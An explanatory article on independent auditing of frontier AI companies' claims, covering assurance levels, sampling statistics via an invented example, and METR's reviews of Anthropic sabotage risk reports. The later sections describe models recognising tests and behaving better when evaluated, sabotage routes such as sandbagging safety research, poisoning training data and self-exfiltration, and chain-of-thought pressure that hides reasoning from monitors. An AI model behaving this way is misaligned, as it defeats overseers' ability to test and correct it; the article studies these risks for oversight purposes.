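# Independent audits of AI companies' claims and whether candid reporting is rewarded

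## What is an independent audit of an AI company's claims?

In an independent audit of an AI company's claims, people the company does not employ or direct check whether what it publishes about its systems and conduct is true. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that describes what the company tested before release and what it found. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue from evidence about how much risk their models pose, and safety frameworks, in which they state which risks they test for and what they will do at given thresholds.

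Nearly all of this is the company's own account. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply. They add that what they consider full auditing, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The existing practice is young and uneven, and people use "audit" for several different parts of it.

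### One sentence from a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Anthropic uses its models to help build the next ones, and it was claiming that this help had not doubled its speed for a sustained period.

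The number two comes from Anthropic's safety framework, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

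People outside the company can check almost none of this. They would need to know which internal measures Anthropic used, what the values were, which earlier period is the baseline, how many months make a speed-up "sustained", and how the company separated the contribution of AI from that of extra chips. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5 and see how well it writes code, but that reveals little about the speed of a research programme that runs partly on unreleased models. Anthropic added that external testing agreed with its determination, but outsiders have to take that on trust too until the testers publish.

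Six weeks later, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This doesn't prove the September sentence false, because the interval extends well below and well above two, and METR's evidence included a model that finished training around or after the card's release. If AI explains most but not all of the speed-up, its contribution is also below 1.9. Still, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

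Readers still can't redo the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore depend on what METR saw, how well it understood that evidence, and whether it was free to disagree.

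### The basic terms

A claim is a company's statement about its systems or practices that evidence could show to be true or false. "We take safety seriously" doesn't meet this definition, but the sentence about acceleration does once someone defines "sustained".

The criteria, the standard against which an auditor judges a claim, must specify these details. They can come from a law, a published standard or, as here, the company's own policy. They matter as much as the data, because a growth rate of 1.9 can pass or fail depending on the baseline and on how much of the growth must be due to AI.

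Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test transcripts, server logs, dated records of decisions, and interviews. Auditors care where it came from, because a log recorded automatically at the time is harder to distort than a summary a manager wrote afterward. A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a filter on a model's answers, a log of who opened a file, or a required sign-off before release. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives people who cannot see the evidence themselves.

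Auditors also sort checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, even if a separate internal team does the work. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the company's business, typically as a customer inspecting a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both. Some cases don't fit these categories well. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have run safety assessments of each other's systems, and a direct competitor is an outsider but has an interest in the result.

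Then there is the difference between verifying a claim and evaluating a practice. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example how much computing power went into training a model. "Evaluation" is their wider word for measuring or analysing systems and the organisations that run them, and in an audit the auditor does this against relevant standards. The two can come apart. Suppose a company states that outside experts had four working days to test a model for biological risks. The statement may be perfectly true, and four days may still be far too few. (In the field, "evaluation" or "eval" also means a test of a model, which causes some confusion.)

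### What people call an audit

The most common kind of audit is a test of the model by outsiders, who may come from a nonprofit, a specialist firm or a government institute. They give the model questions and tasks, usually before release, and record what it does. Their access varies widely. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation.

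NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. The result of such a test shows what one version of the model did under the test's conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

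A reviewer of a risk report reads the company's argument, often in a fuller version than the public one, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, calls this a "holistic review" and lists it alongside two narrower kinds of assessment. One is replication, in which the assessor reruns the company's own tests. The other is methodology review, in which the assessor asks whether a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, a quiz on pathogens might measure knowledge of general microbiology but little of the ability to build a weapon.

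A holistic review gives an opinion about an argument, which can be weak even when its conclusion is right. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that an early warning threshold had already been crossed.

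SOC 2 comes from accountancy and was not designed for AI models. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains it, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report. The report is an attestation, in which the company's management describes a system and asserts that its controls meet set criteria, and the accountant gives an opinion on that assertion. The criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists any exceptions, meaning tested items for which a control did not work as described. Customers normally read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

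A clean SOC 2 report is decent evidence that a company looks after customer data within the system it described, but it provides no evidence about whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The company also decides what that system includes, so a report on its public product may leave out the machines it uses to train models.

A company can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which covers policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and regular review by management. A certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body supervises, reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. If the company conforms, it gets a certificate, usually valid for three years with yearly surveillance visits.

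NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a page from the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body stating that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". The meaning of a certification therefore depends on the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to have and follow a process for assessing risk, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

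Scorecards need the least access. A nonprofit or a group of academics collects what companies have published, scores it against a list of indicators and publishes a grade. Some graders also send questionnaires. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about outside testing before release, OpenAI replied that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British government institutes had tested its o3 model. That is useful to know, but it is still OpenAI's own claim. A good grade means that a company has disclosed the right things and that they look sound on paper. It's a stretch to call this an audit, since nobody has checked whether the documents are accurate.

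### How strong a conclusion is

Accountants and other assurance providers give either limited or reasonable assurance, depending on how much work they did to check a claim. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, reads documents and looks for inconsistencies. For the claim about Opus 5.5, the conclusion would be: "Based on the procedures we performed, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement about its pace of development is not fairly stated." For reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests controls, traces figures back to original records and repeats some of the calculations. The conclusion is then stated positively: "In our opinion, the company's statement about its pace of development is fairly stated, in all material respects."

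The double negative in the first sentence is deliberate, because an auditor who looked only briefly can honestly sign it. A hurried reader will mistake it for the second. "Reasonable" also does not mean certain. Brundage and colleagues point to a lasting "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors understand their job as more modest.

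A SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance about the controls within its scope. An ISO certificate instead certifies conformity to requirements, and outside testers of AI models mostly just write their own views. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels, but they call the lowest level "limited assurance", which can be confused with the existing audit term. When a claim holds except in stated respects, an auditor can give a qualified opinion.

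### What companies claim, and what would test it

Most important claims fall into four groups. The first two examples below come from Anthropic, and the other two are typical of their kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Opus 5.5 has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Tests the company has never seen; a repeat of its own tests with the safeguards off; trials of people working with and without the model |
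| Safeguard | The filters on Claude Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 | The same attacks against both versions; proof that the tested set-up is the one customers get |
| Security | No outsider can copy the files that make up the model | Attempted break-ins by hired testers; access logs; inspection of the training machines as well as the public product |
| Governance | The company follows its safety framework before every release | Dated sign-offs, records of escalated concerns, interviews with staff at several levels |

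The safeguard example shows that a true number can fail to support a claim. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Both can be true if the new filters mistakenly block fewer harmless requests, but a looser filter would also produce fewer blocks. Only comparing how often real attacks succeed against each version would show whether the safeguards are equally robust.

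Capability claims pose a particular problem because a model may behave differently when tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Documents are rarely enough to audit governance, because a sign-off sheet can be complete even when the meeting behind it was a formality. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave this reason for interviewing employees: "They tell you what you're missing." Outside assessors have so far done the least work on governance. Brundage and colleagues found that they concentrate on what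 models can do and pay comparatively little attention to how the companies are run.

### Who does this work in 2026

METR, the most visible outside reviewer, tests models and reviews risk reports. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio covers biology. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for the field, and its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

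Larger commercial firms are also entering the field. The consultancy Accenture has an arrangement to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and accounting and certification firms, including Schellman, sell SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by Schellman's chief executive, criticises a "giant loophole" in the accord and discloses that her firm provides the kind of assurance the article discusses.

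## How does an auditor get from a claim to a conclusion?

Auditors of accounts, factories and computer systems follow much the same steps. They establish exactly what is being claimed, decide what would count as success, identify everything the claim covers, get access, test, hear the company's corrections and write a conclusion. Frontier AI has no settled audit procedure yet, but Brundage and colleagues take most of their version from those older fields. An invented example shows where the procedure gets difficult.

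Suppose an AI company called Acme publishes this claim: "Every flagged request on every product is blocked and logged." Acme and its numbers are invented. A flagged request is one that an automatic filter has marked as a likely attempt at misuse, such as a request for help growing a dangerous virus.

### From a sentence to a test

Acme's sentence is less precise than it sounds, because it gives no dates and three of its words are ambiguous. "Product" could mean an app on Acme's website, or any way of using an Acme model, including versions for single customers and tools for Acme's own staff. "Blocked" could mean that the user got no answer, or that the answer stopped after two paragraphs. "Logged" could mean a full record in a central log, or a line in a file that is deleted weekly.

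The auditor first rewrites the claim so that evidence could show it to be false. The claim about Acme's filter becomes: "From 1 January to 30 June 2026, whenever the filter flagged a person's request on any system that gave people access to an Acme model, they received no part of an answer. The central log also recorded the time, product, account and reason within five minutes." One flagged request that got an answer or left no record would refute this version.

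"Flagged" here means flagged by Acme's own filter, so the claim is very easy to satisfy if the filter flags almost nothing. Whether the filter catches the right requests is a separate claim that needs its own test, in which people try to get harmful requests past it. An auditor who confuses the two claims will overstate Acme's result.

Next the auditor writes down the criteria, before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measurements and threshold for success in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can change the threshold to fit the findings. They concede that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both generally accepted and detailed enough, so for now auditors and companies have to work out much of this case by case.

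Suppose Acme's filter blocks a request but no record of it appears. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in audits of listed companies' accounts, auditors treat controls that work only in combination as a single control. The request therefore counts as an exception, even though the block worked. If the auditor asks for a record and Acme can't produce it, that ordinarily counts as an exception too.

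The criteria also include a tolerable rate, the highest rate of failure at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when the auditor also relies on other tests. These figures come from accounting, where a payment without a recorded approval is often still valid. Answering a request for help with a virus may itself be the harm the control is meant to prevent, so 5% looks lenient for Acme. Strictly speaking, a single failure would disprove a claim about "every" request, and the auditor could not prove the claim from a sample even if it contained no failures.

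Then the auditor lists everything the claim covers, which auditors call the population. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, quotes a definition of the population as the data from which the auditor selects the sample and "about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions". These can be different sets. For example, Acme gives the auditor a list of 12 products. If the list is incomplete, an auditor who samples from it and then writes about "every product" has drawn a conclusion about products that could not have been in the sample.

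The remedy is a second list that was made for another purpose. Billing records work well because companies rarely fail to charge for a product, but they omit internal research tools, which nobody pays for. Records of how Acme allocates its computing power might reveal such a tool, as might a conversation with an engineer. In the example, the billing records arrive after the auditor has drawn the sample, and they show 13 products. The thirteenth is a version that Acme adapted for one large customer.

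The auditor next needs access to evidence. Brundage and colleagues want a written agreement on what auditors may examine, how they may store and use it, and how to settle disputes quickly. Acme's auditor needs the filter's settings and their history, the raw traffic records, the log, and some ordinary accounts for sending test requests. The auditor also has to choose the sample, preferably without Acme watching. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments where auditors can run tests but can't remove trade secrets, and where the company can't observe or influence the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

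### Testing the design, then the operation

A control can work as its makers intended and still not do what the company claims. To test the design, the auditor follows a request through the system and checks what happens at each point. If the control is a filter, for example, the auditor checks whether every product sends its traffic through it, and whether the system holds a request back or lets it through when the filter is overloaded and doesn't respond in time. The auditor also checks whether an engineer can switch the filter off, and whether anyone would find out.

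An auditor can test what happens under overload by deliberately stalling the filter and sending a single request. Even a thousand records of past requests can't show this if they all come from days without overload. A reviewer who only reads documents can assess the intended design but can't run the test. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the documents in its holistic reviews describe how safeguards should work but reveal little about how they perform under stress.

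To test the operation, the auditor examines real requests from the whole period. Acme's auditor should take these from the filter's own record of what it flagged, then look for each one in Acme's log. A sample taken from the log can't reveal flagged requests that were never logged. The PCAOB warns of the same problem in accounts, where an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

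The auditor draws 60 flagged requests at random from the 12 listed products. For each, the auditor checks what the user received and whether a complete record reached the log in time. The auditor finds no exceptions.

### What 60 clean results are worth

Let p be the true share of flagged requests on the 12 products that Acme failed to block or log. A randomly chosen request is fine with probability 1 − p, so 60 out of 60 are fine with probability (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which such a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

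(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

For a sample of 60 items with no exceptions, the 95% upper bound on the true exception rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were that high or higher, such a sample would turn up at most one time in 20. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, where n is the number of cases and α is the chance of a fluke that the researcher accepts. The PCAOB gives an example with the same numbers, in which an auditor who finds no exceptions in 60 items and has a tolerable rate of 5% may conclude that the risk of having been misled by the sample is acceptably low.

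That does not come close to showing "every". If the filter flagged 200,000 requests on the 12 products in those six months, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean nearly 10,000 failures. The auditor would need 299 clean requests to bring the bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. A single exception among the 60 would have refuted the claim and raised the bound to about 7.7%. Since the flags and the log are both digital, it may be easier to match all 200,000 flags against the log by computer and use sampling only to check what users saw, which takes longer.

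The formula also assumes that the 60 results are independent, which is fine for a random sample but not for 60 consecutive requests from one afternoon. The rate is an average over the period, so a low rate doesn't rule out a very bad day. If, on one of the 181 days, the filter kept flagging requests but the system answered them all, a random sample of 60 would miss that day about 72% of the time, assuming flagged requests were spread evenly over the period. The rate is also an average over products, and a product that receives 1% of the flagged requests has a 55% chance of contributing none of the 60. To get the 4.9% bound for each of the 12 products separately, the auditor would need 60 clean requests from each, or 720 in all.

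The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure they see. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, when a study reports no harmful events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If Acme's auditor reads "blocked" in the log without checking what the user saw, and so catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles to about 9.7%.

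The calculation does not measure the thirteenth product's failure rate, q, which could be anything from zero to 100%. No request from that product could get into the sample, so the probability of 60 clean results is (1 − p)^60 whatever q is. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standard-setter, requires auditors to give each unit in the population a chance of selection, and these requests had none.

If the thirteenth product received a tenth of all flagged requests, the failure rate for the whole company could be as high as 0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 14%, but the auditor doesn't know the product's actual share. Taking a bigger sample from the other 12 products wouldn't help, because even 60,000 clean requests would leave q completely unknown.

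### Corrections and the conclusion

Before finishing the report, the auditor shows Acme a draft so that Acme can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this chance at set points in the audit, with their objections recorded so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. It isn't always obvious what counts as a factual error. If Acme shows that the thirteenth product opened in March rather than January, the auditor changes the date. If Acme argues that a version for one customer isn't a "product", the auditor can point to the definition written before testing began, which is a good reason to write it early.

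Acme may also rush to connect the thirteenth product to the filter and ask for a clean report. The auditor can mention this welcome fix, but it came after 30 June, so it doesn't affect the period under audit.

In the paper's outline, an audit report gives the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommendations for fixing problems. The core of the invented report might read:

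> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, Acme's filter flagged requests on the 12 products listed below. We examined 60 of these requests, selected at random, and found none that Acme had failed to block or log. At 95% confidence, the failure rate on these products was below 4.9%. Acme's billing records show a thirteenth product, which we did not test because we learned of it too late. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether the claim holds for every product. Our findings apply to the filter and settings in use during this period.

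The auditor hasn't found Acme's published claim to be false, since the thirteenth product may block and log everything. But Acme also told the auditor it had 12 products, which was false. Whoever compiled the list may have made an honest mistake, but either way the auditor now has less reason to take Acme's word for anything else.

### When a correct finding misleads

A journalist who read that conclusion quickly might report that an independent audit had found Acme's safeguards to be working, which would be wrong even though the audit was right. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which someone examines one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, and treats the result as if it settled the question about the whole company. They describe four ways this happens.

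Acme's thirteenth product is an example of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and people assume the others are like it. AI companies have many versions of their models at once, including previews for partners, adaptations for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Any of these could be riskier than the one the auditor saw.

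"Configuration drift" means that an auditor may have tested a set-up that customers no longer get, or a test copy that never matched what they got. A product built on the same model can behave quite differently once the company gives the model a new tool, loosens a filter, changes the standing instructions or routes some users' requests to another model.

Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional safety and security". A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause the harm as part of a software agent that chains many small actions together. At Acme, an agent could cause harm in ten steps, none of which looks worth flagging by itself, and the claim about flagged requests would still be true. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

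The last kind, "boundary mismatch", concerns security. A company may guard its public service well but leave its training machines or stored model files exposed. Someone who steals the files can run the model without any filter, and Acme's log won't record that use. Theft is a realistic risk, since Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

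They conclude that auditors should above all assess the company as a whole, looking at its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. This seems to match what the public wants to know, although they admit that it is hard to do. A narrow audit that states its limits is still honest and often useful, but it misleads people when someone, perhaps in the company's marketing department, repeats the finding without the limits.

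### Four levels of assurance

How much of a company an auditor can cover depends on time, access and how far the auditor is willing to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues use these three factors to define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how much confidence a conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

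| Level | Time | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Hidden systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
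| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Moderate; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes no active deception | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
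| AAL-3, high | Several years, with ongoing monitoring | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Low; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams | Minimal; the auditor assumes a well-funded company that will cheat if it can | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

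An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept Acme's list of 12 products. An AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of comparing the list with billing records, though Brundage and colleagues still count undisclosed systems among what an AAL-2 audit can miss. An AAL-3 auditor also tracks how the company uses its computing power, so a heavily used but undisclosed product might show up as computing use that the listed products don't account for.

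In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, but acknowledged that people in some other fields wouldn't call so little work an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given some investment. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult at that point, and AAL-4 infeasible. If large investments began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they marked both dates as uncertain.

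Their cost estimates are also loose, at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The higher levels are hard mainly because the auditor has to show that something doesn't exist. To rule out a secret model, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, and even then an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor also has to keep monitoring, because changing one setting can invalidate a finding. This access makes auditors a security risk. Some techniques let an auditor test a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret, but researchers have so far tried them only on small systems outside commercial use.

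Someone also has to carry out the audit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his institute has plans for pilot audits but isn't exactly trying to be the auditor.

### The industry's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has a more modest idea of what outsiders should do. It calls replication, methodology review and holistic review "confirmatory" assessments, because in each the outsider examines the developer's own work. In a "robustness" assessment, outsiders use their own methods, such as running open-ended tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies, or attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum's third purpose is "supplementation", in which outside experts lend the developer skills or staff. This is mostly extra help rather than a check on the developer's claims.

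At Acme, a confirmatory assessor might rerun the company's tests of the filter. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that replication often reveals mistakes in the original testing, or results that shift with small changes in a prompt's wording. Exact repetition is hard because the assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and the original instructions, and models don't give the same answer every time.

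A robustness assessor would attack the filter instead, for example by writing the name of a chemical in an unusual notation. This finds requests that the filter should have flagged but didn't, which a sample of flagged requests cannot contain. The Forum's account covers this kind of test, which Acme's audit lacked.

But neither kind of assessment would have led anyone to the billing records. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly leaves broader auditing and regulatory compliance out of its report. It describes assessments that developers commission when they see fit, and it wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

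The underlying disagreement is over who decides what is relevant. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would examine, so it's not surprising that they prefer the narrower version. Their security concern is valid, since each outsider with deep access is another person who could leak secrets or have them stolen. But a rule of minimum access only works if someone already knows which information matters. Acme, for example, mistakenly thought its list of 12 products was all the auditor needed.

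### How long a finding lasts

The finding about January to June remains valid, but it supports the inference that Acme's filter still works the same way today only for a limited time, and there is no standard length for that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a fixed report on frontier AI can become outdated within days or weeks of publication, and that AAL-1 conclusions in particular don't stay valid for long.

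Auditors would time each check according to how fast its subject changes. A company's governance, safety culture and security habits change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filter settings and the behaviour of the live service can change at any time, so only automatic monitoring can keep up with them.

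Under their proposal, each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would drop to a lower level or await review. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it makes changes that take it outside the requirements.

Nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material. Acme's certificate might become invalid within a week if every adjustment counted, but if only new models did, Acme could loosen its filter right after the audit without losing its certificate.

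The answer also depends on the claim. Suppose that on 9 July Acme replaces the model behind all its products and leaves the filter alone. Tests of the old model's abilities are then little evidence of what the new one can do. The finding about blocking and logging mostly still holds, because the filter and the log are outside the model. The exception is when the new model can act through tools whose traffic bypasses the filter. If Acme instead keeps the old model but makes the filter less sensitive, the filter could still block and log every request it flags while letting through many more harmful requests.

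## What have outside reviewers checked at the leading AI companies so far?

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews, and most of them are about Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it commented on four of Anthropic's risk reports, reviewed a test method at OpenAI, assessed four companies together, and had staff attack the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. For most of this work, METR read what a company had written and asked questions about it, so it did less testing of its own than the word "review" might suggest. It usually said which facts it had accepted without checking.

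### Could Claude sabotage Anthropic?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic piloted a new kind of report, assessing whether its models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose, and published it with one review by other Anthropic staff and another by METR.

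The report covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considers nine ways a model could do this kind of damage, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research, hiding a weakness in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic gave three general reasons not to worry much. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

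According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full and redacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review, and samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour. It also shared the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the framework's thresholds. METR ran no new tests of the model for the review. As background, it used its earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models could complete.

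METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic wasn't holding back anything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR asked the company to let employees see the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR was unable to publish the answers or even reveal which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

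At least one of the answers was wrong. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure may teach a model to keep bad reasoning out of its chain of thought, so a monitor that reads it would miss the problem. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

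This is a good argument for asking follow-up questions. But METR learned about the error from Anthropic, which found it after METR asked, and not from a record. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little to compare it with.

To get a second source, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack. METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. This gives some corroboration, but one employee knows only part of how a company trains its models.

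METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute" either. These estimates measure how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, went into one model than into an earlier one. A modest increase makes a sudden jump in ability less likely. The estimates were also among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment. METR had only Anthropic's statement that the company had received no reports of sabotage-related non-compliance with its safety framework. METR's reviewers have acknowledged that for many claims they had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

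In the end METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", and it might recognise a test in the same way, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative. METR thought this was unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, given the model's limited abilities.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed 3 and 9. Much of the improvement came from Anthropic's changes to the report. METR found the redactions small and on balance justified. Brundage and colleagues put this review at AAL-1, which seems about right.

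### The same argument about a better model

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, again concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, along with a draft of the internal review. It asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but with more reservations.

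METR was "uncertain" about one of the argument's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise as artificial. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested can get excellent results. METR wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 recognised the scenarios as artificial and how that changed its behaviour.

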